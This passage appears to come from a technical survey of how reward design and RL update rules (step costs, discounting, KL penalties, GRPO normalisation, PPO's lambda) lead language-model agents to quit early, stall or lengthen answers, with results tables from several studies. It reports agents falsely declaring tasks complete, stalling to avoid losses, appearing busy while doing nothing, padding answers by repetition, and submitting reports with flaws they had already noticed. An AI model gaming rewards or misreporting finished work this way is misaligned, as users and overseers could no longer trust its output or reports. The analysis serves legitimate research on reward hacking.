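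Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, tested several methods on the same 7-billion-parameter model. Their own method trains the model to imitate its correct attempts of up to 3,500 tokens and ignores all others. The model gains no advantage from being cut off instead of answering wrongly or giving up, because none of these outcomes is penalized.

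| Method | GSM8K accuracy | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.5% | 38.6% | 14,478 |
| ThinkPrune | 92.2% | 31.3% | 7,514 |
| L1 | 91.7% | 30.6% | 3,122 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 92.6% | 40.0% | 4,039 |

ThinkPrune and L1 kept almost all their accuracy on school maths but lost seven or eight points on AIME. The loss seems to come partly from stopping too soon on hard problems, but the training method must also matter, because Zhao and colleagues' model used far fewer tokens than ThinkPrune's and lost no accuracy.

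A result from *DLER* points more directly to premature stopping. Liu and colleagues trained a stronger model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, with a limit of 6,000 tokens. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4% to 63.5%, and its answers averaged 3,867 tokens, although the test allowed about 32,000. They then went back to the original model and added only the largest weight changes from training, scaled down. Answers now averaged 5,013 tokens, and accuracy recovered to 66.7%. However, merging weights can change more than answer length, and a three-point difference is small on a test of 30 problems.

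While working on Kimi K2.5, Moonshot AI also found that models trained under rigid token budgets often keep their reasoning short on complex problems, even when they have more tokens available. Its researchers responded with Toggle, a training method that alternates between two phases at fixed intervals. In one phase, a correct answer earns reward only if it stays within a budget for that problem. In the other, the model can use the full token limit without losing reward.

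Toggle sets the token budget for each problem at a chosen percentile of the lengths of the model's correct answers, measured once at the start of training. For example, if the correct answers had 3,000, 5,000 and 9,000 tokens, the 50th percentile would give a budget of 5,000. In a test on an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, Toggle cut output by 25–30% with a negligible effect on performance.

Toggle applies the budget only when the model's average accuracy on a problem reaches a set threshold. Below that threshold, a long correct answer keeps its full reward in both phases, so the budget doesn't discourage long answers on the problems where the model most often fails.

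## Turn limits, step costs and discounting in multi-turn agents

Agents that use tools usually have a limit on turns as well as on tokens, where a turn is one action and its result. An episode ends when the agent declares the task complete or reaches a limit. Developers can ignore the number of turns when calculating the reward, deduct a fixed amount for each turn (a step cost), or multiply the final reward by a factor below one for each turn (discounting). Step costs and discounting both favour shorter episodes, but only a step cost can make the expected reward for giving up higher than the expected reward for trying.

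### What each ending earns

*ProCredit* trains agents in AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps, with a limit of 50 turns. When an episode ends, a set of tests gives a reward of 1 if the apps are in the right state and 0 otherwise. In one example, a user wants a wake-up alarm moved and two other alarms turned off. An agent scores 0 if it declares the task complete right after reading the list of alarms, if it moves the wake-up alarm but turns off only one of the others, or if it runs out of turns with either of those two still on.

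An agent that falsely declares completion gets the same score as one that times out, because the tests check only the alarms, not how the episode ended. As with any outcome-only reward, the break-even success rate is zero, so giving up early never raises the expected reward.

Other recipes give different endings different scores. *MAGE* (2026) gives language agents +10 for a success, −10 for a failure, and 0 if an episode has no clear result. An agent that wins a game with probability p and otherwise loses has an expected score of 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 if it plays the game out. If its chance of winning is below 50%, it does better to leave the game undecided, for example by stalling until the turn limit if the game allows that. The scoring then rewards prolonging the episode, which a living penalty would discourage.

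### A charge per turn and a discount

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of completing a task if it works for another 30 turns. It could also submit what it has now, with a 10% chance of being right, or quit and receive a reward of 0.

| Scheme | Work for 30 more turns | Submit now | Quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns are free, no discount | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Each turn costs 0.01 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
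| Discount factor of 0.95 per turn | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0 |

With the step cost, even quitting is worth more than continuing. With the discount, continuing is still worth more than quitting, as is always the case when the only rewards are 0 and 1.

A discount can, however, favour an early answer over a better one. If the early answer has success chance p₁ and the later one has p₂ after Δ more turns, the early answer earns more when

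p₁ > γ^Δ p₂.

At γ = 0.95, a 50% chance of success now is worth more than an 80% chance ten turns later, since 0.95¹⁰ × 0.80 is 0.48. The agent therefore accepts a success rate 30 percentage points lower to finish sooner. This counts as quitting if the early answer is unfinished work, but the discounted reward favors answering early whether or not it is.

Oh and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, prove the same threshold in logarithms. A later stop is at least as good as an earlier one if

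(log p₂ − log p₁) / Δ ≥ −log γ.

At γ = 0.95, taking another step is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by at least about 5.3% of its current value. An agent at 50% has to reach 52.6%, but an agent at 2% only has to reach 2.1%. A step cost of 0.01 instead requires a gain of one percentage point per step, whatever the current chance. If five more turns would raise an agent's chance from 2% to 3%, continuing is worthwhile under the discount but not under the step cost. Step costs therefore discourage further work more than discounting does on tasks where success is unlikely.

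Oh and Lee apply the threshold to a smaller decision than ending a task. Their system, StreamStop, monitors a model's reasoning before each action and decides when the model has reasoned enough to act. It earns 1 if the resulting action matches the one the model would have chosen after its full reasoning, multiplied by γ for each checkpoint it waited. This reward trains only the small network that makes the stopping decision, while the reasoning model stays frozen.

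In WebShop, a simulated online store, a 27-billion-parameter model succeeded in 43.0% of episodes with full reasoning, using 5,945 reasoning tokens per episode. With StreamStop at γ = 0.99, it succeeded in 42.8% with 3,464 tokens, and at γ = 0.98, in 40.3% with 2,675. Without reasoning, it succeeded in 13.2%. A discount can therefore remove a lot of unneeded reasoning with little loss of success. But an agent that declares the task complete too early can't recover, as it often can after a poor action in the middle of an episode.

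### Discounting in AppWorld

*ProCredit* provides the most direct evidence of what a discount does to agents that decide when they are finished. Its method reruns a task's tests after every turn and rewards the change in the share that pass. With T turns in an episode, final reward R and progress reward r_u at turn u, the return from turn t is

G_t = γ^(T−t) R + the sum of γ^(u−t) r_u from u = t to T.

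The method subtracts the average return over all turns in the group's attempts, then adds an ordinary GRPO advantage based on each attempt's total undiscounted score. At γ = 0.95, inserting a turn that changes nothing lowers the return of earlier turns by 5% of the discounted reward that comes after the inserted turn, while at γ = 1 their return stays the same.

The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 model on 90 tasks and tested them on 168 others, with three training runs for each setting. The table gives the average share of tasks completed.

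| Model | GRPO, outcome only | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | ProCredit, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 66.3% | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| 9B | 72.8% | 68.2% | 78.2% |
| 35B | 75.0% | 65.1% | 78.7% |

Removing the discount raised completion by about 3 percentage points at 4B, 10 at 9B and 13.5 at 35B. The difference at 4B is close to the variation between runs, but the other two are harder to attribute to chance. At the two larger sizes, the method did worse than plain GRPO with the discount and better once it was removed. Removing the default discount of 0.95 from GiGPO, an earlier method that compares turns starting from the same state, also raised completion by 5.5 points at 9B and 17 at 35B, but made almost no difference at 4B.

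The discounted agents' episodes were also 9% shorter than GRPO's at 4B and 20% shorter at 9B, while undiscounted episodes stayed close to GRPO's length. To see where performance fell, the researchers sorted the test tasks by how often GRPO solved them.

| Model and discount | Easy: turns, success | Medium: turns, success | Hard: turns, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, γ = 1 | 18.4, 93.3% | 23.9, 73.8% | 33.7, 20.2% |
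| 4B, γ = 0.95 | 15.5, 92.6% | 20.2, 69.0% | 29.3, 17.9% |
| 9B, γ = 1 | 16.4, 95.2% | 21.5, 78.7% | 31.2, 19.4% |
| 9B, γ = 0.95 | 14.0, 88.6% | 18.0, 64.8% | 24.1, 9.8% |

The losses fell mostly on medium and hard tasks, which need more turns. *ProCredit* describes success on easy tasks as almost unchanged, which is true at 4B but not at 9B, where it fell by 6.6 points.

On hard tasks, the 9B agent stopped after an average of 24 turns, with a limit of 50, so running out of turns can't explain most of its failures. It probably ended many of the failed episodes by wrongly declaring the task complete. But turn counts and success rates aren't enough to confirm this, or to show how often a few more turns would have led to success.

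The 9B agent seems to have stopped even earlier on hard tasks than the discount justified. It used about seven fewer turns per task, and 0.95⁷ is about 0.70, so the shorter attempts could offset a relative drop in success of up to 30%, but success fell by half. On medium tasks, the drop was about what the discount would justify, and the 4B agent's drop on hard tasks was smaller than the discount would justify. This comparison is rough because it uses averages over successful and failed attempts and ignores the progress rewards. If it holds, the 9B agent would have earned more reward on hard tasks by working longer, even with the discount, and part of the early stopping must be due to the training algorithm.

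One part of the algorithm clearly favours short episodes. When every attempt in a group succeeds, their total scores are equal, so only the discounted returns distinguish them. At γ = 0.95, the shortest attempt received the highest average credit in 92–94% of these groups. With the same attempts and γ = 1, it did so in 5–16%.

This can't be the whole explanation, because discounting only the groups in which every attempt succeeded caused less than half of the drop in completion. Completion at 9B fell from 78.2% to 73.6%, and then to 68.2% when the discount also applied to groups with failures. At 35B it fell from 78.7% to 74.3%, and then to 65.1%. In a successful episode of 31 turns, the final reward is worth 0.21 at the first turn. If the average return over the group's turns is higher than that, the discounted term can lower the probability of the early steps in a successful attempt.

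### Paying for partial progress

The progress rewards in *ProCredit* also affect quitting, mostly by discouraging it. An agent that only reads the list of alarms scores 0, one that fixes two of the three scores 0.33, and one that fully succeeds scores 1.5. The agent can therefore still learn from a group with no successes that doing nothing is worse than doing part of the task. During training, 55% of all-fail groups for the 4B model and 39% for the 9B model contained differences in progress that the update could use.

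But an agent can lose progress as well as gain it, so a small incentive to stop remains. Suppose two of three tests pass, and further work has a 5% chance of completing the task and a 40% chance of breaking a passing test. Completing the task would add 1.17 to the score and breaking a test would subtract 0.17. Continuing would therefore change the expected score by 0.05 × 1.17 − 0.40 × 0.17, or about −0.01, so the agent does slightly better to stop. *ProCredit* proves that its score leaves the best policies unchanged when some policy can complete the task with certainty, but notes that otherwise the score can favour partial completion over a chance of success.

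### Step costs without an exit

Some environments for language agents explicitly penalize each step. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent loses 0.1 for each action, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, and gains 10 for solving the puzzle. An episode lasts at most five turns and ten actions, and rewards are not discounted.

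This resembles a classical living penalty, except that the agent can't quit a Sokoban episode early to avoid it. Its only actions are moves and pushes, and an episode ends only when the agent solves the puzzle or reaches the limit. If the agent could quit, attempting a one-box puzzle would be worthwhile only when its chance of success was above about 9%, because ten actions would bring a total penalty of 1.0 and solving the puzzle would earn 11. The smallest trained model solved 20.7% of its test puzzles, so quitting would have increased its expected reward only on the harder ones.

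The agent can still reduce the penalty by taking fewer actions. Taking one action per turn for five turns incurs a total penalty of 0.5, while using all ten actions incurs 1.0. The five extra actions are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of solving the puzzle by more than 0.5/11, or about 4.5 percentage points.

*RAGEN* uses the same reward values as a paper that predates language agents, *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), whose episodes could run for 120 steps. That paper argues that solving the level is always optimal under its rewards, but this depends on the agent having no way to leave early. Solving a one-box level at the last step would earn 11 in rewards but incur 12 in step penalties, so an agent that could leave at the start without penalty would do better to do so. Without an exit, the penalties accumulate whether or not the agent solves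 the level. Reaching the 120-step limit didn't let the agent avoid future penalties either, because the algorithm could add an estimate of the value still to come, as it should after a truncation.

A step cost can distort results even when an agent has no exit action. *MageBench* (2024), a test for models that work with images and text, found that final Sokoban scores depended mainly on factors such as the number of steps allowed, so it instead used the best score the model reached at any point in the episode.

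In FrozenLake, another *RAGEN* environment, the agent crosses slippery ice to reach a goal. Unlike in Sokoban, it can end the episode early by failing, because falling into a hole ends the episode. Reaching the goal earns 1 and everything else earns 0, so the agent gains nothing by falling in. If FrozenLake had Sokoban's penalty of 0.1 per action, falling in could be the better option. An agent with a 21% chance of reaching the goal in ten moves would expect a return of 0.21 − 1.0 = −0.79, while falling into a hole two moves away would return −0.2. *RAGEN-2* (2026) also uses detailed rewards in Sokoban and a single success reward in FrozenLake, so neither game combines a per-action penalty with a way to quit early. Composer 2 has both, since its length penalty also covers turns and a coding agent can stop at any time.

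Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, penalize an agent by a fixed amount only when an observation repeats one from earlier in the episode. Their agents work in WebShop and in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The researchers wanted to stop agents from getting stuck repeating themselves, which is nearly the opposite of quitting. One agent repeated an invalid action until its steps ran out, and another went back and forth between a fridge and a microwave. With the penalty, agents succeeded more often and made fewer invalid and repeated moves.

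This kind of penalty gives an agent much less reason to quit than a penalty on every step, because it doesn't penalize useful exploration. Dupty and colleagues argue that an agent can avoid it only by reaching a different state. That holds in ALFWorld, where an agent can't end a task without completing it. But in WebShop a purchase ends the episode, so an agent stuck in a loop could also avoid further penalties by buying whatever is on the page. The penalty may also apply to useful steps if a task requires returning to a place that looks exactly as it did before.

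### Agents that stay and do nothing

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how an agent without an exit can still stop working. The title refers to an old puzzle about why an agent that tries to avoid surprise doesn't just sit in a dark room. In ALFWorld, Wang's agents received a reward of 10 for completing a household task within 50 steps and 0 otherwise. They also had to predict their next observation, and were rewarded whenever their predictions became more accurate, up to a total of 0.1 per episode.

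Every run that kept this reward under standard GRPO collapsed. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 34% success early in training but had fallen to zero by step 85, while its predictions became perfectly accurate. A collapsed smaller model repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21% for a healthy one, and visited 1.25 locations per episode instead of 4.6. It also made far fewer invalid moves and its episodes lasted the full 50 steps, so on most measures it appeared to be following the rules and working on the task.

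This behaviour wasn't optimal under the reward, since a single success was worth at least a hundred times as much as perfect predictions. Wang traces the collapse to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which magnifies the prediction rewards in all-fail groups just as it magnifies small length penalties. Making the prediction reward ten times smaller left the advantages about the same size, and the model still collapsed.

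Removing the division prevented the collapse and gave a success rate of 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO without prediction rewards. Leaving all-fail groups out of the update also prevented the collapse, but success reached only 39.6%. Removing the division didn't help once a model had collapsed, because every attempt then failed and every prediction was right, so almost nothing distinguished one attempt from another.

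The comparison runs had a penalty of 0.1 for each invalid action and the same division by the standard deviation, but no prediction reward, and none of them collapsed. A small penalty on some steps therefore doesn't always lead to inaction, even when GRPO magnifies it. In these runs the agent could avoid the penalty by choosing valid actions, which it also had to do to succeed.

### What agents learn when turns are free

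Training with no turn penalty or discounting can produce agents that depend on having many turns. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after GRPO training on coding, tool use, database queries and FrozenLake. A task counted as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded within a given number of turns. The trained models did much better with a generous limit, but their advantage shrank as the limit tightened, and on some tasks the untrained model did better. The trained models showed no clear advantage even where the limit left plenty of room for improvement, so tasks that were impossible in so few turns don't explain the result.

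The researchers then gave both models identical situations and scored their next action. The trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of coding situations and 42.8% of FrozenLake ones, but these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7% when the researchers first inserted a mistake. Starting from those mistakes, the trained model solved 38.5% of the coding tasks and 51.3% of the FrozenLake games, compared with 22.9% and 38.6% for the untrained model.

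So training had mainly taught the models to recover from errors and keep going. Recovery takes extra turns, which explains why a tight limit removes the benefit. An outcome-only reward would be expected to produce roughly this behavior, since an attempt with a corrected mistake earns as much as one with no mistakes. During training on coding tasks, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.33 while the average score of individual steps fell by 0.10.

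Zhu and colleagues calculated the value of each FrozenLake action with a discount factor of 0.95, so an action that leads to the goal by a slower route scores lower even if it is equally likely to get there. Some of the trained model's apparent decline could therefore come from choosing slower routes. The coding scores come from unit tests, so they don't have this problem.

Precise rewards for each step reduced the dependence on long episodes in FrozenLake, where a program can calculate the value of every move. In the tool-use tasks, where this isn't possible, two methods with finer-grained credit did no better than GRPO under tight limits. The researchers therefore propose BudgetMix RL, which varies the turn limit during training, and report better performance across limits. The reward still depends only on the outcome, as with ThinkPrune's token limits, so it encourages the agent to work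 efficiently but does not reward it for quitting.

### A run that stopped after four turns

Finished models also stop prematurely in evaluations. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of a model and the software that runs it on 100 research tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone from the initial idea to a final report, and the average run took 92 steps. One run with Qwen3.7-max ended after four turns and about 65 seconds. The agent had written a hypothesis, rejected an alternative and described what would disprove the hypothesis. It then announced that it was stopping and wrote "Ready for your next instruction." It had run no experiments, and it scored 0.

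Fei and colleagues classify this as premature termination, which they define as giving up at the first sign of difficulty. But the agent's last sentence suggests it expected a reply. In another run, the same model started a background job, promised to check the results and asked what the user would like to focus on next. The software killed the job, and that run also scored 0. The researchers attribute the second failure to the agent mistaking an automated run for a conversation, and the same mistake would explain the first.

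Several other causes would produce the same transcript. A per-turn penalty in training could have taught the model to stop early, or example conversations could have taught it to pause after each stage of a project. The agent may also have mistaken the first stage for the whole assignment. Fei and colleagues warn that fixed time and token limits may contribute to premature endings in general, though such pressure seems unlikely after 65 seconds. The score of 0 doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because it comes from the evaluation and isn't evidence of the rewards the model received in training.

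Experiments could separate some of the possible causes of an agent's stopping. If researchers told the agent in its prompt that nobody would reply, and it then carried on, it had probably been stopping because it misunderstood the setting. If the model stopped equally often before and after reinforcement learning, the reward would probably not be the cause. To show that a step cost was responsible, researchers would have to train the same model with and without one and compare how often each version stops.

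Such abrupt endings seem uncommon. Together with two other faults, stopping early makes up about 3% of the 12,712 faults that an automated judge found in the 800 runs. Agents far more often ended early by submitting a report with a serious flaw they had already identified, which happened in 82.5% of runs. One agent compared its forecasting method with a neural network that had barely learned anything, called the result uninterpretable in its own review, and still opened the report with it. Retraining the network or adding a simple baseline would have taken one line of code.

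## Pressures on length from the training algorithm

The reward determines which policies are best, but training can change the length of answers even when every length earns the same reward, because the update rule determines how a model moves between policies. The early stopping in *ProCredit* and the increase in answer length that Tang and colleagues saw seemed to come partly from the update rule.

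Unsolvable problems help separate the algorithm's effect on length from the reward's. If a model fails every attempt and every failure scores the same, no length earns more reward than any other, so a steady change in length must come from the algorithm or from what the model learns on other problems.

### The KL penalty as a charge per token

The KL penalty is the part of the algorithm that most resembles a living penalty. Developers who use PPO usually deduct it from the reward at every token. Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, write the reward for token t as

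r_t = R × [token t is EOS] − β log(π(o_t) / π_ref(o_t)).

R is the answer's score, and the bracket is 1 for EOS and 0 for any other token. π is the token's probability under the model, π_ref is its probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty can be negative on a single token, but its average at any position is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, which is never below zero.

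Each extra token therefore deducts zero or more from the reward on average, and Ye and colleagues conclude that the penalty lowers the reward of long answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) makes the same argument about PPO and suggests that the penalty may keep answers from growing. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) states that the summed penalty equals the average penalty per token times the length, so a fixed β acts more strongly on longer answers.

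The total penalty can be large. With β = 0.02 and an average divergence of 0.001 per token, each token reduces the reward by an average of 0.00002. This equals the per-token length penalty that gave a 10,000-token attempt a break-even success rate of 20%.

Ye and colleagues offset the KL penalty with a bonus for length. Correctness makes up 80% of their reward, and the rest is −C divided by the number of tokens, which rises towards zero as answers grow. The bonus consistently lengthened answers, although in many cases models exploited it by repeating themselves. Without the bonus, Llama-3.1-8B's answers to maths problems didn't grow, while Qwen2.5-7B's answers grew on maths but not on coding. A KL penalty therefore doesn't always prevent growth, and the runs can't show whether it was the reason some answers didn't grow.

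### What the KL penalty makes optimal

The KL penalty applies only where the model's token probabilities differ from the reference model's, unlike a living penalty, which applies to every token. A model can therefore write 10,000 tokens without any deduction if its probabilities match the reference model's throughout.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) uses this property to explain a different kind of collapse, in training that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The model can increase agreement by changing only the few tokens that state the answer, which incurs a KL penalty on those tokens alone. Changing the reasoning too would incur a penalty on many more tokens. The KL penalty therefore favours keeping the reasoning and its length unchanged while the answer collapses.

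The best policy under a KL penalty has an exact formula. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) restates the standard proof that it gives an answer y the probability

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the answer's score and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof rewrites the objective as a constant minus β times the divergence between the policy and π*. This is highest when the two are equal.

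If every answer has the same score, as on an unsolvable problem, the exponential cancels and π* is the reference model itself. The best policy then gives up exactly as often as the reference does. A living penalty of c per token changes the optimum because it multiplies the probability of an ℓ-token answer by exp(−cℓ/β). Suppose the reference gives up at once in 5% of attempts and otherwise works for 10,000 tokens and fails. With the KL penalty alone, the best policy also gives up in 5% of attempts. Adding a living penalty of 0.00002 per token, with β = 0.02, raises this to 99.9%.

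The same formula covers problems that the model can sometimes solve. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, Z is above 1, so the best policy gives up less often than the reference model does. At the optimum, the KL penalty never makes giving up more common than it was in the reference model.

Stopping unusually early also incurs a KL penalty. If the reference model gives EOS a probability of 1 in 1,000 at some point, a model that always stops there has a divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, at that point. If the probability is 1 in a million, the divergence is about 13.8 nats.

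Early stopping can still reduce the penalty for a model that has already drifted from the reference. In the example with an average divergence of 0.001 per token, another 10,000 tokens would add 10. If the model can't change how it writes those tokens, its optimal probability of stopping is about 96% at a point where the reference stops once in 1,000 times, and about 2% where the reference stops once in a million times. Moving its writing back towards the reference would reduce the penalty further and would lose no reward on an unsolvable problem. But the model uses the same weights for every prompt, and training on solvable problems may keep moving them away from the reference. A KL penalty can therefore make a model more likely to stop early during training, even though stopping early has no advantage at the optimum.

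### A collapse on unsolvable problems

The KL penalty may push a model toward shorter answers even when rewards provide no learning signal. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO on four olympiad problems that it couldn't solve. Rewards and advantages stayed at zero, but the researchers report that the model quickly converged to answers of fewer than 80 tokens, "likely because shorter responses incur lower KL penalties than longer ones".

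The run suggests that a model can start stopping early even when the reward does not encourage it. It is weaker evidence of how common early stopping was, because the paper's plot shows the minimum length. Each training cycle had eight attempts at each of four problems, so one very short attempt would lower the minimum even if the other 31 were long.

The evidence for the KL explanation is weak. The paper includes no comparison run without the KL term and doesn't give the value of β. The explanation also fits PPO better than GRPO. In PPO, the penalty is part of the reward, so a critic can learn that further tokens bring further deductions, and EOS gets credit for avoiding them. GRPO puts the KL term in the loss instead and averages it over the tokens of each answer, so a short answer gets the same penalty as a long one with the same divergence per token.

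GRPO's KL penalty for each token is w − log w − 1, where w = π_ref/π. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives its gradient as (1 − w) times the gradient of the token's log-probability. A model that starts as a copy of the reference has w = 1 everywhere, so the penalty's gradient is zero for every token. The advantages were also all zero, so something else must have moved the model first. Small numerical differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains on it may have done so, because the Adam optimizer can turn tiny gradients into steps of ordinary size.

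Once the model has moved away from the reference model, GRPO's KL term pulls its next-token probabilities back, including an inflated probability of EOS. But it doesn't reward EOS for avoiding the divergence that later tokens would have added. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that the resulting gradient is biased, and that adding the log ratio to the reward instead gives an unbiased one. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) similarly reports that some implementations ignore the sequential nature of text and compute only part of the gradient.

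Fatemi and colleagues' experiment on easy problems doesn't fit their explanation well either. They trained the same model on eight maths problems until it solved them all, which again left the KL term as the main signal. If shortening answers were the easiest way to reduce the penalty, answer length should have collapsed there too. Instead, it fell during the first half of training and fluctuated during the second.

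*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested a KL penalty in training that rewarded models for measures such as their own confidence. Answers tended to collapse in length. A penalty with β = 0.005 kept them longer and delayed the collapse, but didn't prevent it. In one setting, training degenerated into maximum-length answers without the penalty and collapsed towards short ones with it. The study doesn't repeat Fatemi and colleagues' experiment, because its rewards weren't constant, but it shows that a KL penalty often works against shortening.

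Many reasoning models now train without a KL penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) explains that the penalty keeps a model close to the text on which a learned reward model is accurate, which is unnecessary when a program checks the answer. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model would need.

### How PPO credits the end of an answer

PPO can also favour longer or shorter answers without a KL penalty. The cause is λ, a setting that determines how far back from the end of an answer the final reward reaches. With no discounting, PPO estimates the advantage of token t as

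A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …,

where each δ measures how far events departed from the critic's estimate. Ye and colleagues and Fatemi and colleagues both set λ to 0.95.

Suppose a model fails every attempt and receives −0.5, but the critic still predicts 0 everywhere. If the model emits EOS now, that token's advantage is −0.5. If it writes another 100 tokens first, the current token's advantage is −0.5 × 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about −0.003. Both choices earn the same reward, but the update discourages EOS far more than continuing. If every ending earned +1 instead, EOS would have an advantage of +1 and continuing about +0.006, so the update would favour stopping.

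Fatemi and colleagues prove a related result about the loss. Let R be the final reward minus the critic's last estimate, and T the number of tokens. For a long answer, the average loss is roughly

−R / (T(1 − λ)),

plus an error from the critic's earlier estimates. At λ = 0.95 and R = −0.5, this is 0.01 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000. For R = +0.5 the signs reverse, and the shorter answer has the lower loss. They conclude that negative rewards favour longer answers and positive rewards shorter ones. At λ = 1, the main term is −R whatever the length, though errors in the critic's estimates can then grow with length.

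The theorem alone doesn't prove that answers will grow, because PPO calculates its gradient on answers the model has already written and can't reduce the loss by lengthening them. Comparing EOS with another token gives a clearer reason to expect growth. Both arguments depend on the critic being wrong. If it correctly predicted −0.5 throughout, R would be zero and the pressure would disappear. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the critic starts near zero and that the limits on its updates keep it from quite reaching the true value.

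The researchers tested the negative case with PPO on the same four olympiad problems. Every attempt scored −0.5, and answers grew longer as the policy loss fell. They treat this correlation as direct evidence that minimising the loss drives length. But averaging over more tokens shrinks the loss whatever causes the growth, so the correlation would have appeared even if something else drove length. The growth itself is more informative, because a constant reward doesn't favour longer answers. A run with λ = 1 isn't a clean comparison, since the critic's training targets began to grow exponentially at around step 100.

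For a model that fails often, this pressure has the opposite effect to a living penalty. A negative score for failure discourages the model from ending the attempt, either with a wrong answer or by giving up. Discounting a score of −1 for failure also favours delay, but it changes which policy is best, whereas the pressure from λ lasts only as long as the critic's error.

For the positive case, Fatemi and colleagues trained two reasoning models on eight maths problems that the models could sometimes solve. The reward had no length term. MMLU-STEM, in the last rows for each model, consists of multiple-choice questions in science and engineering.

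| Model and test | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 4,842 → 1,965 | 84.2% → 81.0% |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 12,104 → 6,752 | 32.5% → 30.0% |
| 1.5B, MMLU-STEM | 2,597 → 821 | 40.6% → 53.1% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 3,718 → 2,041 | 92.9% → 90.3% |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 10,510 → 6,632 | 53.3% → 51.7% |
| 7B, MMLU-STEM | 1,093 → 701 | 50.7% → 58.1% |

The algorithm may not have caused all of this. Before training, the smaller model's wrong answers on MATH-500 averaged 11,519 tokens and its correct ones 3,518, so reinforcing correct answers would already have favoured shorter ones. The reward could also favour stopping early. A correct answer in the required box scored 1, a wrong one −0.5, and an attempt with no boxed answer −1. By the comparison used for token limits, a quick boxed guess has a higher expected reward than continuing if the chance of being cut off is more than three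 times the chance of success, even if the guess is certain to be wrong.

Fatemi and colleagues recommend shortening answers by adjusting λ rather than by penalizing each step. They warn that a step penalty could lead a model to end its response early. Adjusting λ doesn't change the reward, so it can't make stopping early optimal.

### A reward on almost every token

A positive reward at each step has the opposite effect to a living penalty. In Russell and Norvig's grid, it made the agent avoid both exits forever. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, found something similar in a language model. They first trained a model on example answers, then used PPO to push it further in the same direction. The reward for each token was

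log(probability after training on the examples / probability before).

Almost every token received a reward of zero or more, whether or not it improved the answer, and EOS received no reward that distinguished it from other tokens. During PPO, the model's answers grew longer and their quality fell. The researchers fixed this by summing the log ratios over the whole answer and giving the total as a reward at EOS.

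The researchers explain that the fix removed the model's incentive to write excessively long answers. But the fix changed how PPO distributed credit, not the total reward of any answer, because the log ratio of a whole answer equals the sum of the log ratios of its tokens and the researchers didn't discount later rewards. If long answers were optimal before, they were still optimal afterwards.

Suppose every token earns 0.01 and the critic predicts zero. After 500 tokens, the model can stop or write 500 more. The total is 5 for stopping and 10 for continuing under either scheme, but with λ = 0.95 the advantages differ greatly:

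| When the reward arrives | Advantage of EOS | Advantage of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| At every token | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| All at EOS | 5 | Almost 0 |

Rewarding the model at every token encourages it to keep writing, while rewarding it at EOS encourages it to stop. With a perfect critic, both schemes would encourage it to keep writing. The fix therefore worked because the training algorithm didn't fully optimise the reward, and a better critic or longer training might bring the problem back.

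### Dividing by the length of the answer

GRPO has no λ, but in its original form it averages the loss over the tokens of each attempt before averaging over attempts:

(1/G) × the sum over attempts i of (1/|o_i|) × the sum over tokens of their loss.

Here G is the number of attempts and |o_i| the length of attempt i. The effective push on each token is therefore its advantage divided by the length of the attempt. In the earlier group of four attempts, this gives:

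| Attempt | Tokens | Advantage | Push on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct answer | 400 | +1.5 | +0.0038 |
| B: wrong answer | 600 | −0.5 | −0.0008 |
| C: "I can't solve this" | 50 | −0.5 | −0.0100 |
| D: cut off at the limit | 1,000 | −0.5 | −0.0005 |

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* identifies this as a length bias. The update reinforces tokens more strongly in short correct answers than in long ones, and discourages tokens less in long wrong answers than in short ones. It pushes down the EOS in attempt C, which gives up, twelve times as hard as the EOS in attempt B, which is a longer wrong answer. With an outcome-only reward, dividing by length therefore discourages giving up quickly.

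The bias reverses if giving up has a positive advantage. In the all-fail group with a length penalty, giving up after 50 tokens had an advantage of +1.52, or about 0.03 per token. A correct answer of 4,000 tokens with an advantage of +1.73 gets about 0.0004 per token. Dividing by length would therefore reinforce each token of the short response about 70 times as strongly as each token of the long solution.

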